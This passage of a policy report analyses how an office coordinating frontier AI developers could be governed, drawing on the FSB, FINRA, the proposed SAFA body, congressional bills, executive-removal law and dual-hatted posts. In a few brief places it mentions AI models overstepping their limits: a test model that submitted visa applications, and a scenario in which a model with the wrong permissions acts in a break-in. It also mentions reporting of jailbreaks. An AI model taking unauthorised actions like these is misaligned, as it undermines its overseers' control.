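Some bodies have neither a statute nor much of a contract, and get their authority from the governments that brought their members together. The most developed example is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks, financial regulators and international bodies. By its own terms, the FSB's charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The FSB can't fine anyone, and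 its main decision-making body, the Plenary, acts by consensus.

Members do accept certain commitments under the charter, including a commitment to apply international financial standards and undergo peer review. A country review usually comes two or three years after the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have assessed the country's financial system. It works roughly like this:

1. The country answers a questionnaire about what it has done since that assessment.
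2. Experts from other members, with help from the FSB's staff, question its officials and draft a report.
3. A committee of members discusses the draft, with the country's representatives in the room.
4. The FSB publishes the report and its recommendations.

The FSB also runs thematic reviews, which compare how all members have applied one standard, and it reports progress to the G20. A finance minister who ignores the standards may therefore have to explain this to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the other G20 members. Investors and the International Monetary Fund read the reports too. In Bovens's terms, the FSB has an overseer and an opportunity for questions, but the consequences depend on how others react.

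This works for information but much less well for standards that are expensive to adopt. The last part of Basel III, the international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, was due in January 2023. The European Union applied most of it two years late, and Britain postponed it to 2027. The United States also missed the date, and all three kept their seats on the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

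An AI office could copy the Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) reviews more easily than the authority behind them. FSB members are public authorities, many of which can turn an agreed standard into binding rules for banks. If developers reviewed each other, the companies on the committee would also be the ones that had to comply. They would have to review competitors' secrets, and might review each other leniently in the hope of the same treatment. The FSB model fits better if governments, or their AI safety institutes, are the members and review how each country supervises its developers.

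A single government can also act as convener, as the US government did for the Accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the Accord as mostly about voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. The Accord provides no penalty for missing that deadline.

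But developers know the government has other powers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that an executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its newly released model, Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas reports that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The think tank calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

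A developer that refuses a "voluntary" request from Washington takes a real risk, so an office with this kind of backing could get a lot done quickly. But the threat comes from officials who can change their minds, drop a demand in exchange for something else, or lose the next election, so the office can't tell its members in advance what will happen if they refuse. Pressure that never becomes a written decision is also hard to challenge.

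### Customers and insurers

Card payments are an example of authority that comes from customers and suppliers. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks founded a council that writes security standards for card data. The networks require banks to follow these standards, and the banks require the shops they serve to do the same. A shop can refuse, but may then have to pay penalties or stop taking cards. The council needs no power over shops because the networks' contracts already cover them.

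Thomas suggests that developers form a voluntary body to write testing guidelines and submit them for approval to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models. The US government would then buy AI only from developers that follow the approved guidelines, which needs no new statute. The president could also sponsor the developers' agreement under the Defense Production Act, an industrial mobilisation law, which would protect it from antitrust liability.

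A developer that refused or left would lose federal contracts but keep its other customers. Losing those contracts would probably matter a lot to a company built around government work and little to one that sells advertising. Conditions of sale also apply only to models that someone wants to buy. A developer that uses a dangerous model only for its own research has no customer to lose, though the contract could also cover internal models.

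Insurers can require a developer to meet the office's standards before they sell it cover, or charge it more if it doesn't, as they do in the nuclear industry. This puts pressure on the developer if a law, a lender or a customer requires it to have insurance. Without such a requirement, a very large company can bear its ordinary losses itself. No insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, and insurers would care mainly about losses they might have to cover, which aren't the same as harm to the public.

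### From a federal AI regulator to SAFA

Most of the AI proposals of 2026 took FINRA as their starting point. In June, Google proposed a federally supervised body on that model, which it called a FARO. In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay proposing a standards body that would test the most powerful models before release. He left open whether it should be a self-regulatory organisation or a public–private partnership, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Industry would provide most of the money because, he argued, the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He wanted it running before the end of the year.

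Both proposals cover foreign models as well as American ones. Google proposes that each country eventually test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Thomas would require foreign companies to follow the rules but give them no vote on them. Foreign developers might reasonably see such a body as little different from an American regulator, so Thomas's design would suit a national body much better than an international one.

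US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Thomas thinks the SEC knows how to supervise such bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber and biological threats. He would build the supervisor around CAISI instead. He also points out that the proposals agree on setting standards but leave out who would check compliance and what would happen when a developer contests a finding.

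The federal version stalled over the summer. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a draft executive order that failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same report in The Information, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both could be true, since the opposition may have led officials to lose interest. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

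The three companies' answer is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. The details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. According to them, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- work out how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made;
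- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members wanted it to supplement CAISI's tests because they doubted CAISI had the resources to keep up. The group also hadn't decided who would be a member. It didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. It isn't clear how, since SAFA couldn't bind a company that hadn't signed anything. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

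SAFA would take on FINRA's functions without the features that make FINRA effective. No law would make developers join, no agency would approve its rules, and a company that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers "have not been set out". The private nondelegation doctrine limits bodies that use government power, so a purely contractual SAFA could act faster, expelling a member without waiting for an agency. But a quick expulsion would matter only if customers, insurers or governments care about membership.

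Competitors also have a reason to distrust SAFA. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies writing them. Three companies that write the tests and certify the auditors could put smaller rivals at a disadvantage, even unintentionally, by choosing procedures that only a large developer can afford. A rival could take that complaint to the SEC under the FINRA model, but under the current plan for SAFA it would have to complain to SAFA itself or go to court.

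SAFA does not appear to have launched. The three companies hoped to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and by early December there was no sign in the press that they had.

### The three bills in Congress

Three bills would instead each give the power to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. They would also set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

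| Bill | Sponsors and stage | Who evaluates models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), who has revised a bill that she and Jay Obernolte (Republican) launched in July | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican); discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding standards, limits on the pace of development, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
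| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat); announced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases a model |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast developers' capabilities grow, or the inputs to development, and require a given level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could also set the same limit for all developers, which would address the problem of one delaying a model while its rivals carry on, but only among companies within reach of US law.

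The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July version used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it also required incident reports within 72 hours, created a public register of large frontier developers, and had Congress's audit office check every year whether auditors remained independent of the companies they audit. That version would have barred states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that, under Trahan's summary of 19 November, the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in place. The latest versions of the three bills would not override stronger state laws. This is good for safety in those states, but a coordinating office would still have to deal with several sets of rules.

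Thomas thinks good AI engineers cost $1 million a year, more than Congress normally lets civil servants earn, so he expected Congress to prefer a private body. The bills' sponsors have chosen a public regulator anyway. FRONTIER and MONITOR partly avoid the pay problem by leaving the evaluations to outside organisations, but under SAFE the government would have to recruit the evaluators itself. Under any of the bills, a private office could still draft technical standards for the regulator to adopt, or do the early work of vetting verification organisations. A developer that left the office would still be subject to the regulator.

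None of this is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would normally need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster and eleven to override a veto by Trump, who has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

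## The powers, appointment and removal of the single executive

Developers could coordinate without an executive by meeting regularly and deciding everything together. Whether that would work depends on how many developers there are, how much they trust each other and how much they need to do jointly.

### Three ways to govern a network

Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), distinguish three ways for independent organisations to run a network with a common goal. The members can govern it themselves on roughly equal terms. One member can lead the others, as a hospital might lead the clinics around it. The members or a government can also set up a separate body, such as a coordinating office, whose only job is to run the network. This body may be a single person or an office with a director, staff and a board.

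Provan and Kenis think that no form is best in general, and that each works under different conditions:

| Who governs | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on common goals | Need for joint skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members together | Widespread | Few, probably fewer than six to eight | High | Low |
| One lead member | Sparse, and centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
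| A separate body | Moderate; members monitor the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

"Joint skills" are those the network needs but its members may lack, such as monitoring quality, settling disputes and dealing with outside funders. The number of members matters because every pair has a relationship to maintain. Three members form three pairs, six form 15, and ten form 45.

Frontier developers are few enough to govern themselves (SAFA has three founders and the Frontier Model Forum has six members), but the work takes a lot of joint skill and they trust each other too little to do it. Somebody has to test for dangerous capabilities, read confidential incident reports and talk to several governments. Few developers would let a rival's employees read about their security failures, which also rules out having one member lead the others. A public agency can sometimes lead instead,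 as one did in the development of Rotterdam's harbour. CAISI might do this for American developers, but foreign ones would probably object.

That leaves a separate office, which is an imperfect fit because it needs fairly high agreement on goals and Meta rejects industry-wide coordination altogether. It would therefore do better to start with willing members and a narrow set of tasks. Provan and Kenis based their conditions on earlier research and their own observations, but many of their examples come from health and social services, and companies with this much money at stake may behave differently.

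### Why one person should answer for the office

Suppose an engineer at the office finds weak signs that a model can help attack water utilities. A manager calls the result inconclusive, a lawyer cuts a sentence to protect a trade secret, and a committee of members approves a two-page summary. Six months later, someone uses the model to attack a water utility, even though everyone's actions were defensible and nobody decided to ignore the danger.

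Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and Bovens also discusses it. A single executive gives outsiders someone to question, and also has a reason to make sure, before anything goes wrong, that warnings reach the top.

The US Constitution's drafters had a similar reason for choosing a single president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Voters can replace a president, but a coordinating office has no voters, so Hamilton's argument applies to it only if somebody else can dismiss the executive.

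Thompson thinks we distort responsibility when we blame people for their rank, even the person at the top, or when we blame the whole group. He would ask what each official caused, and whether that official acted knowingly and freely. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to find cases of joint action in which individual responsibility falls short. Even if they are right, somebody has to answer for the office while investigators work out what the engineer, the manager and the lawyer each contributed.

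The opposite danger is that the executive is blamed for something outside the office's control. Suppose a developer hides a failed test, the members never gave the office a right to inspect, and the model then does serious harm. Dismissing the executive would look decisive, but the developer and the members who withheld that right would face few consequences. Good candidates would start to turn the job down, and whoever took it might recommend halting every model to be safe.

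The executive should have to explain everything the office did, but should lose the job only over problems that the executive knew about or should have discovered, and had the power to address. For this to work, the executive has to record any refusal by a member to cooperate. If a member won't hand over its test results, for example, the executive tells the board in writing, and the member and the board have to answer for what happens next.

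A single executive can also leave, and a successor can answer for the office but may not know why the previous head made a particular choice. Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job and gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The office therefore needs a deputy who is ready to take over, and the executive's contract should require them to answer the board's questions for a year or two after leaving.

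### Six decisions and who should make them

In the larger separate bodies that Provan and Kenis describe, a board handles strategy and leaves operations to the executive. Some of a coordinating office's decisions involve both. Recommending that a developer halt a model, for instance, is urgent but could cost the developer a lot of money. A reasonable rule is that the executive makes decisions that are urgent or easy to reverse, and the board makes those that have lasting effects or could badly damage one member.

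The following division assumes an office based on a contract, with a board on which people independent of the developers have a majority.

| Decision | Who decides | Who is consulted | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a standard | Board, on the executive's proposal | Members, outside experts, and developers that haven't joined | Three-quarters of members, within 30 days |
| Demand records | Executive | The member concerned, about secrets and legal limits | An arbitrator |
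| Call an emergency meeting | Executive, or any two board members | Nobody | Nobody |
| Publish a finding | Executive | The member concerned, which has five working days to correct errors | Board, but only to protect security or trade secrets |
| Suspend a member | Board, on the executive's recommendation; the member's representative can't vote | The member concerned | An arbitrator |
| Recommend a halt | Executive | The developer and the office's technical staff | Board, within 72 hours |

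If a statute put the office under a government agency, the agency would need final authority over standards and serious penalties, as the SEC has over FINRA.

The executive investigates members, so letting the same person write the rules would be unwise. Members can veto a standard because they might otherwise leave, but only if three-quarters of them agree, which means five members in a body of six and all three in SAFA. The executive can demand records without going to the board first, because the developers' representatives on the board would otherwise learn about an investigation before it started.

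Publication is the hardest of the six to allocate. A critical finding may be the strongest sanction available to an office that can't fine anyone, and a board with developers on it would be tempted to soften the text. But a mistaken finding could cut a listed company's value by billions in an afternoon. Giving the member time to correct errors reduces that risk, and limiting the board's grounds for intervening stops it from suppressing a finding merely because it is embarrassing.

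The executive can only recommend a halt, so the developer can refuse unless it has agreed by contract to comply. Suppose the developer in the March 2027 break-in tells the office about it on a Friday evening. The executive demands the model's logs that night, recommends that the developer stop the model from working on code unattended, and calls a board meeting for Saturday. By Sunday the logs show that the developer had given the model the wrong permissions in one product, and the board withdraws the recommendation. On Monday, reporters can ask the executive why the office recommended a halt and the board why it withdrew it.

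An executive would have more time with an unreleased model. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

### Removal by members or by an independent board

Whoever can dismiss the executive can influence every decision the executive makes alone. The simplest arrangement is for members to appoint and remove the executive. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, hired its first director. But under this arrangement, if the executive recommends halting a member's model, that member can then vote on whether the executive keeps the job.

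The voting rule for removing the chief executive matters a lot in a small body. If SAFA's three founders could decide by majority, two of them could remove the chief executive after a single unwelcome finding. If the vote had to be unanimous, one company could protect a chief executive who was doing it favours. Adding members would ease both problems, but the voters would still be the companies that the executive is supposed to check.

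A board avoids this if it is independent of the developers. TechCentral reports that Hassabis wants a board with a majority of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. If developers choose the experts and decide whether they stay, the developers can still remove the executive, only more slowly. Directors should therefore serve a single term, and the independent ones could choose their own successors. A board that picks its own successors can become complacent, though, so someone outside it needs the power to remove a director for misconduct.

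The executive could have one fixed term, perhaps five years, so that nobody could use reappointment as a reward. The contract should list grounds for removal, such as misconduct, incapacity or repeated neglect of duty, and disagreement with a finding shouldn't be one of them. Strict grounds would also protect a mediocre executive, so it would be sensible to let two-thirds of the independent directors dismiss the executive for other reasons, provided that they publish their reasons.

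### Removal by government

Congress used to be able to protect the heads of some US agencies by requiring the president to have a good reason to dismiss them. The Supreme Court has removed most of that protection.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), one of the main cases, concerned a body rather like the proposed AI regulators. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The SEC appointed the board's members and could remove them only for good cause. The Court assumed that the president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for cause. It held that these two layers of protection together left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection and kept the rest of the scheme, so the SEC could then dismiss members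 at will.

*Trump v. Slaughter* dealt with a single layer of protection from removal. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, and the majority held that the president must be able to remove people who use such executive powers at will.

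The ruling also ended a legal advantage that boards had over single heads. During Trump's first term, the Court let him fire the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because a single director ran it rather than a board (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Congress can no longer protect an AI regulator that has these powers simply by putting a commission in charge.

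A government-appointed executive who only tested models and published the results might keep some protection from removal. The majority noted that Congress has chartered bodies with no executive power, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. It also cited an older case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But the Court declined to say where executive power ends, and an executive who could order a halt or impose a fine would almost certainly be unprotected. The Court also left open whether the Federal Reserve's particular history makes it an exception.

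In June Amodei argued for a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral. The president could dismiss the head of such an agency at any time, and very probably the head of the new regulator under any of the three bills in Congress too.

Roberts would count this as a gain for accountability. He wrote that when officials use power badly, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that agencies independent of the president are still exposed to politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. Both points have some force. But voters choose a president on hundreds of issues, and a decision about one AI model is unlikely to rank high among them. A president who wanted a favoured company's model released could dismiss the official blocking it and appoint someone more willing to approve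 it. This is plausible, since the White House has already lifted restrictions on two developers after informal negotiations.

The president couldn't dismiss the head of a purely private office such as SAFA, but private legal form alone may not protect a body's head from dismissal. The PCAOB was legally a non-profit corporation, yet both sides in the 2010 case accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. Congress had created it, and a government agency appointed its members. If Congress wants an AI body that the president can't control through dismissals, the body should choose its own executive, as FINRA does. Governments could still have the right to ask its board to consider dismissing the executive and to get a reasoned answer.

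### SAFA's search for a chief executive

SAFA's founders were looking for a leader before they had decided on its members. ETV Bharat, citing The Information, reported that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, about becoming chief executive. They also contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan reported that the working group had considered several well-known figures, but it had not independently verified the story. There has been no public sign since then that anyone has accepted the job.

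Krishnan worked for Trump and Prabhakar for Joe Biden, so the companies apparently weren't looking for a member of one party. They may have wanted someone whom officials in Washington would take seriously. Provan and Kenis describe a tension between a network's standing with outsiders and with its own members. They expect a separate body to alternate between the two, often switching after a crisis over the one it neglected. A former White House official would help with governments, but engineers at the member companies might listen more readily to someone who has run safety tests.

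Fame also gives a chief executive some protection, because firing a famous person makes news and someone with a reputation and other job offers can threaten to resign in public. That protection disappears when a less prominent successor takes over. The reports don't say who would appoint SAFA's chief executive, for how long, or who could remove them.

### Is one executive easier to capture than a committee?

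A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. One objection to a single executive is that companies have to win over only one person, rather than three members of a committee of five, with flattery, threats or the prospect of a well-paid job.

A rough calculation supports the objection, up to a point. If the companies have a 20% chance of winning over any given person, they have a 20% chance of winning over a single executive. If a committee of five decides by simple majority instead, and the companies' chances with each member are independent, they have only about a 6% chance of winning over at least three members.

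But that result doesn't always hold. If the same companies choose all five committee members, the chances of winning over each member aren't independent, and one bad selection process can produce five friendly members. Even if the chances are independent, a committee is worse than a single executive when each person has a 60% chance of being won over, because the probability of a captured majority is then 68%.

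The voting rule can reverse the result too. If the committee needs four votes out of five to act against a member, companies that want it to do nothing need only two sympathetic committee members. If each has a 20% chance of being sympathetic, the probability of getting at least two is about 26%, which is higher than the risk with a single executive. Developers under investigation will usually want the office to do nothing, so this case is probably more relevant than the simple majority. It is also harder to hold anyone responsible when a committee fails to act, which is the problem of many hands again.

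Dividing decisions as the table shows limits the damage from either kind of capture. A captured executive can't suspend a friend's competitor, because the board decides suspensions. The executive can demand records without the board's approval, so a few captured board members can't prevent it. The remaining weakness is that an executive could quietly drop investigations. The office could require the executive to give written reasons for closing one, and let staff take a shelved finding directly to the independent directors. Any two board members can already call an emergency meeting to discuss the finding.

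The prospect of a future job with a member is harder to deal with. The office could ban the executive from owning shares in a member, and from working for a member for two years after leaving. Developers pay so well that few qualified people would accept the ban on working for members unless the office compensated them. Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year. At that rate, two years' compensation would be $2 million, which members of this size can easily afford.

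## Designs for dual-hatted offices

An executive barred from working for a member could still hold a second post elsewhere, for example in a government. An office is "dual-hatted" if its head holds two posts with separate mandates (purposes and duties set by laws, owners or founding documents). A new office can gain a lot from the staff, standing and information its head brings from an established job. But the two posts' duties can clash, and somebody has to decide which come first.

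Governments have tried several versions:

| Office | The two mandates | Who appoints the head | Staff and money the head commands | What the second post brings | Who settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Central Intelligence (until 2005) | Run the CIA; coordinate the other US intelligence agencies | President, with the Senate's consent | The CIA's; little control over the other agencies | The CIA's secret sources and analysts | The director where possible, otherwise the president |
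| Joint head of the NSA and US Cyber Command | Collect electronic intelligence; run military cyber operations | President, with the Senate's consent | Both organisations' | The NSA's knowledge of foreign networks | The joint head, then the defense secretary or the president |
| EU High Representative | Carry out member states' common foreign policy; coordinate the European Commission's work abroad | EU leaders, with the agreement of the Commission's president | A diplomatic service; the Commission manages most of the money | The Commission's expertise on aid, trade and sanctions | Treaty rules, then EU leaders |
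| Chair of the Financial Stability Board | Lead the board; run or help run a national authority | The board's members; the home country fills the national post | The national authority's; the board has a small staff under a secretary general | A supervisor's view of banks and markets | The members, by consensus |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal AI policy; run an intelligence, trade, defence or personnel body | President | The leaders' own agencies'; no separate budget is publicly known | Intelligence about AI and evidence from investigations | President and White House chief of staff |

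### The Director of Central Intelligence

From 1947 the Director of Central Intelligence had three jobs: running the CIA, coordinating the other intelligence agencies, and advising the president. Running the CIA gave the director thousands of staff and a regular reason to see the president, and a director who only coordinated would have had neither. But most of the other agencies belonged to the Defense Department, which spent roughly four-fifths of the intelligence budget. The director helped plan those agencies' budgets but couldn't run them or dismiss their heads.

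In December 1998 the director, George Tenet, wrote in a memo that the United States was at war with Osama bin Laden's network and that he wanted no people or money spared. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) thought the memo was meant for the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that the memo was meant for the other agencies, so little changed.

The Director of Central Intelligence used to run the CIA, coordinate the other intelligence agencies and advise the president. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that no recent director had done all three jobs well, and that coordination usually suffered. Congress split the posts that December. A new Director of National Intelligence took over coordination and advising the president, and by law can't also head the CIA or any other intelligence agency.

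The drawback of splitting the posts was that the new coordinator no longer had an agency to command. In 2009 the DNI, Dennis Blair, wanted to choose the senior American intelligence representative in some foreign capitals, a role traditionally filled by the CIA's local chief. The CIA's director, Leon Panetta, objected, and the White House sided with him. Blair left the following year. A coordinator without an agency needs either clear legal powers or a superior's backing in disputes, and Blair didn't have enough of either.

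### The joint head of the NSA and Cyber Command

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command runs the military's operations in computer networks. The head of the NSA, a military officer, has also led Cyber Command since the Pentagon set it up in 2010. The command had few staff of its own at first and relied on the NSA's experts, tools and access to foreign networks, so putting the NSA's head in charge was a quick way to get it working.

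The missions of the NSA and Cyber Command can conflict over a single server. If an enemy's commanders use it to send orders, the NSA will want to keep reading them, while Cyber Command may want to shut the server down before an attack. The joint head can hear both teams and decide within an hour. Two separate heads would have to take the dispute to the defense secretary or the president. That would be slower, but each side would have to convince someone who runs neither organisation.

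Congress made a split difficult in December 2016. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, must first certify together that ending the arrangement wouldn't create unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness. In outline, they have to confirm that:

- both organisations have the technical infrastructure they need;
- systems exist to plan and command cyber operations and keep them from interfering with each other;
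- Cyber Command's tools and weapons are good enough for its missions;
- it can collect the intelligence it needs and prepare operations in advance;
- it can train its people, test its tools and rehearse;
- its main operational force is fully ready.

These conditions almost entirely concern whether Cyber Command could function on its own, rather than whether one person can do both jobs well.

Reviewers have disagreed about whether one person should lead both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. A panel that President Barack Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks recommended a split in 2013. Obama declined, but by the end of 2016 he favoured one. Officials in the first Trump administration pushed for a split in December 2020, shortly before leaving office, but did not get the required certification. In 2022 a study group under Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint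 Chiefs, found substantial benefits in keeping the joint post, and the Biden administration kept it. Trump fired the joint head, Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 and later nominated Joshua Rudd to both posts, so the arrangement continued into 2026, sixteen years after it began. It was first used to help a new organisation, but it has been very hard to end, partly because Cyber Command had less reason to build its own capabilities when it could borrow the agency's.

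### The EU High Representative

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, gives the EU's High Representative two roles. The High Representative chairs the meetings of EU foreign ministers and carries out the common foreign policy that the member states agree on, usually unanimously. The same person is a vice-president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and coordinates its work abroad. Kaja Kallas has held the post since December 2024.

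The treaty specifies which rules apply to which job. The High Representative follows the Commission's procedures only for Commission responsibilities, and only so far as they are compatible with the foreign-policy role. If the European Parliament passes a vote of no confidence in the Commission, the High Representative has to give up the Commission post but not the foreign-policy one. The Commission's president can ask the High Representative to resign from both posts, but EU leaders have to agree by a qualified majority.

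Staff and money are less neatly divided. The High Representative runs a diplomatic service staffed by officials from the Commission, the secretariat of the member states' Council, and national foreign ministries. EU embassies answer to the High Representative, but the Commission can also give them instructions in its own fields, such as trade. The Commission also manages most of the money for programmes abroad. The High Representative can therefore speak for a policy but needs the cooperation of colleagues in the Commission to pay for it.

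### The chairs of the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) chooses its chair from among its members for a three-year term, renewable once. Its charter creates no legal obligations. All the chairs so far have been senior central bankers. Mark Carney led the FSB while he was governor of the Bank of Canada and then of the Bank of England, and Klaas Knot left both the FSB and the Dutch central bank at the end of June 2025. The current chair is Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England.

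A central bank governor who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB) knows what bank supervisors are worried about and can call other governors directly. But the chair can't give orders to any member, and a full-time secretary general runs the staff in Basel. Many of the staff are on loan from central banks and ministries, but under the charter their duty is to the FSB alone.

Bailey's posts at the FSB and the Bank of England already conflict. The FSB wants countries to implement the Basel III capital rules, but six months before he became chair, the Bank's regulatory arm announced that Britain would delay them. No one has authority over both institutions, so no one can tell him which to favour. The other members can accept this because the chair has so little power. If the chair could suspend a member or publish a finding alone, they would probably want someone without a national post.

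### The Super Intelligence Force and its charter

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) on 4 October 2026, five days after six companies signed the Accord. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. SIF therefore coordinates federal agencies rather than developers, but it handles much of the government's contact with developers.

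The White House announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) without publishing its powers. Politico and The Wall Street Journal then reported on a copy of the charter, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs SIF. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also names two participants from outside the government: David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

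The charter requires a report within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible effects of too much regulation. It also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that SIF formally adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120-day period. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027 and will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

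SIF itself may last only 120 days. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* cites a White House summary that says the government established the group for that period. Unless Trump extends it, SIF would expire less than two weeks after the last of the deadlines that the Accord's signatories accepted in December, and would barely have time to check whether they had met them.

At the first meeting the leaders divided up the work:

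- **Reporting and response.** Michael is developing a system through which developers would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- **Critical infrastructure.** Kupor leads this committee.
- **Law enforcement and responsibility.** Ferguson leads a committee that includes the Justice Department and the FTC.
- **The Accord.** Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on putting it into practice.

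SIF also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability".

None of this gives SIF the power to fine or inspect a developer or to stop a release. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, according to CNA. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority it carried, or whether that included setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

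SIF's leaders have nevertheless spoken as if they had such powers. In the week of the first meeting, they told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that SIF's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael's reporting system was still a plan, so SIF was warning companies about late reports before it had defined what counted as late. Developers will probably take the warning seriously because the people who issued it run agencies that can investigate them, buy from them or test their models.

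Kupor has hinted at a firmer approach, telling CNBC on 12 October that the government wouldn't just wait for companies to say they had done their work. He suggested that independent auditors could report to a company's board while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

### Clayton and Ferguson's other posts

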